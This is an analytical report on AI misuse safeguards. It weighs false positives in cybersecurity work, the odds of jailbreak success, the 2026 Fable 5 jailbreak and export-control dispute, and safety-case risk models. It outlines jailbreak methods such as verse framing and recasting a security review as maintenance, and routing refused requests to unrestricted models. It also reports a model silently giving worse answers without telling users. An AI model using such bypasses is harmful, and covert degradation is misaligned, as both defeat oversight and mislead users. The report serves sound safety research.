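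Cisco Talos says that a few months earlier, the leading cloud models were so much better than the alternatives that their guardrails were worth accepting. It thinks this changed as open-weight models caught up and models such as Fable arrived with tighter restrictions. It still wants organisations to have safeguards, but ones they control themselves, by hosting a model, renting servers that run a model of their choice, or sharing one across an industry. It also describes a fallback that is the reverse of Anthropic's, in which software detects when the cloud model refuses and sends the request to a smaller, unrestricted model.

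Cisco sells security products and data-centre equipment, so it could profit if companies took this advice, and Talos does not mention this interest. Talos tells organisations to measure how often models refuse their requests but gives no refusal rate of its own. It makes a good case that the penalty exists but does not establish how large it is.

InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article from July, relays complaints from three security companies about these refusals. Chris Anley, chief scientist at NCC Group, explained that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. An apparent flaw may be out of an attacker's reach or appear only in a rare configuration. A safeguard that permits the search for flaws but blocks exploits therefore stops defenders before they can confirm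 what they have found. People in the industry also complained that, even after a developer had verified them, the same request might get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal the day after.

Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, said such policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models. But Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, said his colleagues use cloud models mostly to take software apart and study it, and look for flaws and build exploits on local systems to keep the material under the company's control. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars. Some of this work would therefore stay on local models even if the cloud models never refused. All three companies also have a commercial interest in looser safeguards. Crowdfense trades in undisclosed flaws, so its requests would probably look a lot like an attacker's.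 According to InternetUA, the researchers' proposals are fairly modest: wider access for verified teams, clearer rules, and action against specific abuse instead of bans on whole categories of request.

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a furious blog post from November, gives an example from outside the security industry. A product engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in his own project. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. He could have applied for verified access, but he objected to waiting several days, handing over identity documents and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. Instead, he used GLM 5.3 on European servers, which confirmed the flaw, fixed it and checked the repair. He offers no evidence for his suggestion that Anthropic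 might want regulation to keep out competitors. But his story shows that a mistaken block can harm people other than the user, because an unfixed flaw leaves the product's customers exposed.

Users can respond to a refusal, but they may not notice when a safeguard makes an answer worse. According to Fortune (2026), Fable 5's system card, a long document of safety disclosures, revealed that the model would give users worse answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling them. AI researchers and developers protested within hours of the release. An organisation that followed Talos's advice and counted refusals would miss these losses, because nobody would know the answers had been made worse.

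With the invented values from the earlier example, the safeguard stops attempts that would have caused $8 million of harm and costs legitimate users $2.5 million. It breaks even when about 69% of the blocked attackers find equal help elsewhere. If wrong blocks cost $10 each instead of $5, because some leave flaws unfixed, it breaks even at 37.5%. The critics are therefore right that the two halves of their complaint reinforce each other, since when a safeguard also hinders defenders, a larger share of the attackers it blocks must lack a good alternative for it to break even.

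Most of this evidence comes from people blocked by a safeguard, and nearly all of it comes from cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers do much of the same work with the same tools. It has little bearing on classifiers for biological weapons, because few people need to know how to make such a weapon to defend against it. The complaint also depends on attackers switching to other models as readily as the critics do. A skilled criminal group probably can, but it is less clear that an impulsive amateur would set up an unrestricted model after a refusal.

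### Better uses of the effort

Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, doubts that safeguards can stop skilled attackers and would put more effort into limiting the damage. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla 2026), a working draft dated July 26, he calls guardrails "modestly effective" for hosted models, which run on the provider's own servers. He describes an arms race in which researchers keep finding new jailbreaks, some as simple as phrasing the request as verse or asking the model to write a scene for a novel. He doubts that jailbreaking will become hard soon, if ever.

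He is more pessimistic about sophisticated users and thinks preventing their misuse of AI is impractical. Well-funded attackers can use open-weight models even if they have no special knowledge of AI. He writes that safeguards on hosted models will at best force such attackers to supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results. He gives no success rates, so "modestly effective" is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

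His verdict also depends on the kind of misuse. He thinks hosted image generators could probably block most explicit content but would struggle to block only some of it, because software can't check consent or reliably tell a young adult from someone just under age. If mainstream platforms enforced strict rules, the volume of abusive images could fall significantly, but he also cites research suggesting that closing one large deepfake site merely moved activity elsewhere. He considers it unclear how well safeguards can distinguish cyberattacks from legitimate research.

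Rescorla therefore wants policy to concentrate on the effects of misuse. He is frank about the weaknesses of the alternatives:

| Misuse | What Rescorla would strengthen | Weakness he concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Repairs to critical systems and widely used open-source software, including AI-assisted rewrites in safer programming languages | Attackers may find flaws before defenders can distribute repairs, and people struggle to review large amounts of AI-written code |
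| Disinformation | Cryptographic labels that show where genuine content came from | Few devices add the labels, and editing or sharing a file often removes them |
| Fraud with faked voices or video | Better authentication of callers | Fraudsters persuade victims to act quickly and outside normal channels |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Controls on ingredients, checks on orders for dangerous agents, and police and intelligence work | Many of the ingredients are readily available |

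All of these defences are partial too, so safeguards can't be the worse investment just because they are partial. To show that money would do more good elsewhere, a critic would have to estimate how much harm an additional dollar prevents in each place, and Rescorla doesn't attempt this. He concludes that managing misuse takes several approaches, including guardrails on hosted models. His paper supports the claim that safeguards are not enough, but not the stronger claim that they are not worth having.

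Some of Rescorla's alternatives also depend on capable models. He reports that Bun, a widely used piece of programming software, moved to the safer language Rust in less than two weeks with the help of Anthropic's Fable model. He also notes that Mozilla credited Anthropic's Mythos model with finding 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. A cybersecurity safeguard that often interrupts such work slows the defences he recommends.

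Some AI safety researchers argue that people who want to prevent the worst catastrophes should not focus their effort on misuse through a developer's own service. They reason that enormous damage from hacking or mass persuasion would probably take a huge number of requests, so people would notice early and governments could restrict access. Unauthorised attempts to build more advanced AI would also take heavy use, which developers could detect by checking random samples. Biological weapons fit this pattern less well, but the researchers expect the difficulty of laboratory work and the scarcity of competent people who want mass death to remain serious obstacles, and they think developers could simply remove biology from the training data. They worry more about an AI system that escapes human control, because it could supply the skill and persistence that most would-be terrorists lack, and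 people might not be able to shut it down.

The argument about biology rests on guesses, and its supporters accept that many people who know more about the subject think the danger is large. Filtering is also harder than the supporters suggest, and it would deprive legitimate biologists of a useful tool. Even if the supporters are right about priorities, that is a reason for researchers to choose some projects over others, not for a developer to switch off a classifier that already works. Researchers who study jailbreaks can accept that the subject deserves only a small share of the field's effort, perhaps 5% or 10%, and still think the work is worth doing.

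How much safeguards take away from other work depends on whose time and money they use. Anthropic's engineers couldn't regulate chemical suppliers if they stopped building safeguards, and the company's latest published classifier design adds very little to the cost of running a model. Safety researchers' time and governments' attention are probably scarcer. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that governments' attention is misdirected. They write that if safety were a property of models, companies could certify their products and courts would have a simple test of liability, so everyone has a reason to believe that it is. They offer this to explain why the belief is popular, but give no evidence that it led any government to neglect other defences.

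### If false positives fell to zero

Developers are trying to block fewer legitimate requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that the number of blocked requests fell by 55% in early tests of Claude Fable 5.2, and that Anthropic considers the new model's protection no weaker than its predecessor's. Blocked requests include harmful ones, so this figure is not the fall in false positives. If false positives disappeared completely, f in the formula would be zero and the safeguard would no longer burden legitimate users. Its net value could then be negative only because of what it costs to build and run.

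The argument about burdens would be much weaker. The engineer could fix his product without showing a passport, and security teams would have no safety penalty to measure. Attackers could still move to open-weight models, which would make the safeguard less useful, but a safeguard that doesn't burden honest users is worth having even if it stops only a few people.

Whether the argument about context still held would depend on how the developer eliminated the errors. If a classifier, perhaps using verified identities, could separate good uses from bad, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong. If the developer had simply stopped blocking anything ambiguous, Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right that the phishing email gets through. Their point would then explain why the safeguard misses so much, but it would not be a reason to remove it.

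If a classifier never blocked an honest user, only the argument about effort would still hold in full, because it doesn't depend on false positives. The classifier would still do nothing about an open-weight model on an attacker's own computer, and the people who improved the classifier could have been repairing hospital software instead. Which work they should have done depends on how much harm each kind prevents, which none of these critics has measured.

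## The case for judging a safeguard by what gets through

Supporters of narrow safeguards and critics who object to their drawbacks both judge a safeguard by the attempts it stops, but disagree about how much stopping them is worth. A stricter view looks at the attempts that get through. This view is most persuasive when a single success would be catastrophic, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack that shuts down a national power grid. A developer could block almost all such attempts and still fail, because the one it missed would do nearly all the harm.

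### From the share blocked to the chance of a success

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of getting past a safeguard, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance that the safeguard stops a single attempt is 1 − p, and the chance that it stops all of n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

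In Anthropic's automated test of its Constitutional Classifiers, 4.4% of the jailbreak prompts got through. The table shows the chance of at least one jailbreak succeeding at that rate and at two lower rates.

| Number of attempts | 4.4% get through | 1% get through | 0.1% get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 36% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 89% | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 87% | 18% |

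At a 4.4% success rate, at least one success is more likely than not by the 16th attempt. Halving the rate lowers the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts only from 89% to 67%. Getting that chance below 1% would require a safeguard that misses no more than about one attempt in 5,000.

The earlier formula for net value assumed that every successful attempt adds the same harm, so a safeguard that stops more attempts prevents proportionately more harm. That assumption fails if the first success causes the whole catastrophe and later ones add little. Without classifiers, 86% of the test prompts succeeded, so at least one of 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The classifiers stop more than 95% of attempts, but over 50 attempts they reduce the chance of the catastrophe by only about a tenth.

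A safeguard that prevents a tenth of the expected harm from a catastrophe could still be worth far more than it costs, so the calculation gives no reason to switch the classifiers off. It bears on whether to release the model. If holding the model back would avoid most of the risk, a developer that can't make even one successful attempt unlikely enough should hold it back, whatever share of attempts its safeguards block.

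### What the calculation leaves out

Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance of success can be lower or higher than the formula gives. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled enough to succeed 44% of the time and the other nine never succeed. The average rate is still 4.4%, but an attacker picked at random who makes 50 attempts has about a 10% chance of success, not the 89% the formula gives. If 50 people picked at random make one attempt each, the chance that somebody succeeds is still 89%. The formula is therefore more accurate for a crowd than for one persistent attacker. The true chance can also be higher than the formula gives, because attackers learn from their failures, and anyone who finds a method that works can reuse or publish it.

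Repeated attempts also give the developer a chance to notice the attacker. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a strategy of making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and of using monitoring to shut down successful attacks quickly. To support this strategy, the company requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, which it says has real costs for its business.

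Monitoring could lower an attacker's chance of success. If each blocked attempt carried a hypothetical 10% chance that the developer would shut the attacker out for good, an attacker with a 4.4% success rate would have about a 32% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts, down from 89% without that risk. But Anthropic's statement gives no detection rate, and attackers can open new accounts. A wide safety margin also makes monitoring harder, because when a classifier blocks many harmless requests, a few blocked requests are weak evidence that a user means harm.

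One answer from a model is rarely enough to build a weapon that takes months to make. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 7% chance of succeeding at least five times, and less than one chance in 10,000 of succeeding at least ten times. But a universal jailbreak could supply all ten answers. Needing several answers is also less of an obstacle in cyberattacks, because a single working exploit for widely used software can let an attacker into many systems. Cyberattacks were the misuse at issue when the US government intervened against Fable 5.

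### The release of Fable 5 and Amazon's report

Anthropic had treated this line of models as dangerous. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations because it feared people could use it to attack computer systems, as IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model* reported. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse", and that they were now robust enough for a general release.

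On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but it had also warned that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

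Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards normally blocked. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to raise his concerns, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

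Accounts of what Amazon had found differ widely. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which relies largely on administration officials, reported that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said the workaround led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

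Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who defended the researchers' prompts as ordinary defensive work, gave more detail in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems, but it helped when they presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Reading it gave her better information than other commentators, but Anthropic had chosen to show it to her and ask for her opinion.

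### The order and the reasons for it

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how the government tried to resolve the matter on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details.

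Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

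Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave only a general reason for the restrictions. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the company's models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that he cited laws about such uses but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times).

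One can read the order as applying the strict standard, under which a single known way past the safeguards is enough reason to withdraw a model. Some officials' remarks support this reading. One complained to Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, a complaint that applies to every developer that releases a model with imperfect safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that officials were not persuaded by Anthropic's argument that other models could easily do the same things, and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities.

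Other remarks suggest narrower standards. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that, on the night of the order, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. By that standard, the acceptable risk would depend on how ready the defenders are.

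Several officials blamed Anthropic's response more than the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request and that the administration then reluctantly issued the order (Fortune, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. If the officials' account is right, the government was judging how quickly a developer reacts to a failure, a standard that a developer with imperfect safeguards could meet.

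Officials may also have had a reason unrelated to the quality of the safeguards. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* tied the order to worries that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos. According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak that Amazon found, though the evidence was unclear. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with the company.

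In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model," not on a phone call. He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global's report on the hearing (2026) does not indicate that he described the evaluation's results or named an acceptable level of risk.

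The strict standard therefore explains some of what officials said, but it doesn't fit how the dispute ended. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic still said that people would find more jailbreaks. If the government had insisted that nothing get through, it could not have approved that release.

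### Anthropic's reply and the new classifier

On the night of the suspension, Anthropic objected that applying this standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers." That follows if one narrow jailbreak is enough to withdraw a model and if Anthropic is right that every safeguard now in use is vulnerable to such jailbreaks. But one official suggested applying the standard only to models at or above the level of Mythos, which would stop a few of the most capable models and leave the rest on sale. Someone who believes such models could cause a catastrophe might welcome that result.

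Anthropic also replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested less capable models and reported that many, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it named in its test of the single exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

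If the comparison is accurate, an attacker would have gained no uplift from the results in Amazon's report. The comparison is weaker evidence about what the same technique could do elsewhere. Testing on code with known or planted flaws shows whether a model can find problems that people already know about, but not whether the technique would have helped an attacker find an unknown flaw in well-defended software, where Fable 5 might do better than Haiku 4.5. Anyone who judges a safeguard by the worst thing that could get through would also want a test for unknown flaws in such software.

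While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too sketchy to help an attacker. Johnson, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, gives the figure as 99.9%, a stronger claim than Anthropic's. The difference is large on the strict yardstick, because over 50 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 39% with a classifier that blocks 99% and 5% with one that blocks 99.9%.

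Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that soon after Fable 5 came back, some users complained that it had become more restrictive about coding and censored basic biology questions. Moussouris had predicted this kind of drawback, arguing that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software, because the prompts had worked by asking for repairs.

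Most of the evidence for Anthropic's case comes from Anthropic, including the comparison with weaker models, the 99% figure and the judgement that the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos. It says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That verdict is public only in Anthropic's words, and Anthropic does not attribute any of its more specific findings to CAISI. As Johnson quotes him, Lutnick publicly confirmed that his department worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he didn't mention the tests or their results.

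When the new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same flaws and reproduce the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. The classifier therefore prevents little or no harm in the examples from Amazon's report, and it adds false positives. It might still be justified if it also stops similar requests in which Fable 5 would have given an attacker more help than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic did not claim that it does. The strict standard can lead to repairs like this because it counts every failure, including those that give attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

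### Reactions to the order

Some critics said Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), wrote that a company that keeps advertising its model as a weapon should expect that "eventually a government takes you at your word." A policy expert told Fox Business that the administration would naturally be tough on a company that leads the discussion of AI safety and then seems reluctant to deal with a safety concern.

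These critics have a point about how Anthropic presented the release. The company had said that it held back earlier Mythos-level abilities because they were dangerous, and that new safeguards made Fable 5 fit for the public. Officials who believed both statements had reason to be alarmed when somebody got past the safeguards. But whether Amazon's technique reached the dangerous abilities depends on what the model did in the tests, not on the company's warnings. Girnus did not endorse export controls as a remedy. He noted that earlier attempts to restrict exports of software, such as strong encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed.

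In an open letter dated June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. They said it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. Most of them had not seen Amazon's paper, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the jailbreak was. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, also thought the order made little sense. According to Kahn, Marcus predicted it would encourage Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to return to China.

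Lawyers and former officials objected to the method. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The Straits Times reported that export-control experts doubted the department's authority, because customers use these models over the internet and the rules don't cover remote access. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, said the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking."

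Without a published standard, developers could not tell in advance which jailbreaks would stop a release. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board, also called for a stable and predictable process.

The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, opposed the order but thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. He believed that the government must be able to demand that such a model be withdrawn for a good reason, and that it deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. He wrote that people then need to examine the claims, and he concluded from Moussouris's account that there had been no jailbreak. Under his approach, a report of a serious failure could justify a short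 suspension while experts check it, but a longer one would require evidence that the failure gave attackers something dangerous.

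## Which attackers safeguards stop

The share of attempts that a safeguard stops, s in the earlier formula, depends on the kind of attacker. A classifier that stops nearly every amateur may take an expert only a day to bypass. People who disagree about a safeguard's value often have different attackers in mind.

### What attackers need from a model

A novice who wants to cause mass harm needs help with almost everything, from choosing a method to working out why it failed. That means asking many questions over a long period, as Anthropic assumed when it designed its ASL-3 measures, so a safeguard has many chances to block the attempt.

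Moderately skilled criminals can run an operation but often can't build the tools for it. They want a model to write and fix their code, and most of those requests look like ordinary software work.

An expert could carry out an attack without a model but wants to do it faster. Experts can ask narrow questions that reveal little about their purpose, correct the model's mistakes and supply whatever it refuses to provide. They may need only a few forbidden answers. But experts in a dangerous subject, such as trained virologists, may be beginners at jailbreaking a model or getting past a classifier.

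States have their own experts, money and computers, so losing access to one company's model does little to hinder them. Some use commercial models anyway. Google reports that state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China use AI at every stage of their cyberattacks. One group with suspected links to China used Google's Gemini to research its targets and to get technical help once it was inside a victim's network. Monitoring can expose such a group even when safeguards barely slow it.

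### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with outside researchers on a way to calculate how effective a safeguard is against novices. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that wants to show that its model adds less than a fixed amount of risk. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm.

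The calculation covers only novices. In the safety case, the developer claims that the model could push risk above the limit only by helping novices, relying on experts' interpretation of capability tests. If the model also helps professionals or states cause such harm, the argument fails however well the safeguards perform.

The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Specialists write harmful requests that represent what an attacker would ask, and paid testers try to get the guarded model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives. This gives a curve for each tester relating hours spent to requests answered. Constant account bans would disrupt the test, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open and adds the estimated time they would have lost to each ban. A separate group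 of testers tries to get new accounts to provide that estimate.

An uplift model then turns the hours into risk. For any situation, the expected damage per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and again for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the risk the model adds. (The published formula for the world without the model contains the success curve for the unguarded model. This looks like a misprint, because Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for success without AI.)

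To find p(t) for the guarded model, the developer stretches the curve for the unguarded one:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker who asks Q questions a month needs r/Q months to ask r questions. With safeguards, getting answers to the same questions takes another E(r) months of jailbreaking, which the testers measured. Attackers therefore reach the same chance of success later, and many will have given up by then.

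Suppose, for illustration, that novices make ten attempts a year, that a success causes $1 billion of damage, and that the developer's limit is $50 million of added expected damage a year. If jailbreaking adds two months to each month's worth of questions, an attacker needs three months to get as far as someone with an unguarded model gets in one.

| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts per year | Chance of success without the model | With the unguarded model | With the guarded model |
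|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 6 months | 1 | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.035 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Expected damage is $35 million a year without the model, $330 million with the unguarded model and $60 million with the guarded one. The unguarded model adds $295 million, which exceeds the limit, while the guarded model adds $25 million and stays within it. The same ten people try each year, but the safeguards remove more than 90% of the added risk by exhausting the attackers' patience.

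The result depends heavily on the testers' findings. Suppose someone finds an easier jailbreak, so that a month's questions take only half a month of extra work. If the guarded success rates rise to 0.5%, 3% and 7%, the model adds $155 million a year, about three times the limit.

Most of the other inputs are guesses. Specialists have to estimate how many novices will try, how long they will persist, how much damage a success would do and how often they would succeed without AI. Capability tests help estimate the success rate with the unguarded model, but specialists still have to judge what the scores imply about real attacks. The safeguard test measures only E(r), using professional testers. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is usually better than none.

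The paper also concedes that some of its model's assumptions are false. The model treats attempts as independent, for example, although one attacker can publish a jailbreak that helps the rest. It also assumes that novices keep asking the guarded AI the same questions in the same order, however long that takes. With a strong enough safeguard, the formula therefore gives them a lower chance of success than people who use only the internet. A real attacker would stop trying to get past the classifier and go back to a search engine.

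Under the safety case, testers keep looking for jailbreaks after the developer releases the model, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets. The developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was soon enough. The plan depends on attacks being slow. Clymer and colleagues leave open what a developer should do about harms that take only a few days or a few requests, so their method suits biological weapons better than much of cybercrime.

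AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one possible way to connect test results to release decisions. A developer could instead argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or that society has become better prepared for the attack.

### How long expert testers take

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares the effort testers needed to jailbreak two leading models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, a roughly fortyfold increase in effort. AISI attributes such progress to added layers of safeguards and to developers' work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. But it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the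 jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

For an expert at jailbreaking, seven hours adds little to a project that lasts months. Most of the work on a universal jailbreak is also done only once, because the attacker can reuse it for question after question until the developer fixes it. That is a much weaker barrier than the one in the example above, where every month of questions took two more months of work. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its testers to develop a similar attack, but it doesn't say how long, and that is the number that matters most for the safety case.

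The improvement is also uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in safeguards against a narrow set of requests. More capable models are also not necessarily harder to attack. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

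Results for cybersecurity are newer. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.6, as relayed by the security vendor Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. These accounts are too imprecise to establish a trend, but they give no sign of another fortyfold improvement.

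In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with ten tries would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with more than 99% against Sol. The improvement would therefore hinder someone who gives up after one or two refusals much more than someone who persists. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, which should make persisting harder.

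An attacker's effort can also be measured in money. The research organisation FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. An amateur with a few hundred dollars would probably fail against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the novice described by Clymer and colleagues has up to $30,000, and FAR.AI's result does not rule out a jailbreak that costs between $14,000 and $30,000.

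Automation can quickly reduce the time and money needed to jailbreak a model. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers acquire similar tools, the hours a human expert needs to break a safeguard will be a poorer guide to how well it stops novices.

### What novices gain from a model in the laboratory

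Stopping a novice prevents harm only if the model would have helped. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

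The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference of one person is well within what chance would produce.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with language models did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task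 about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

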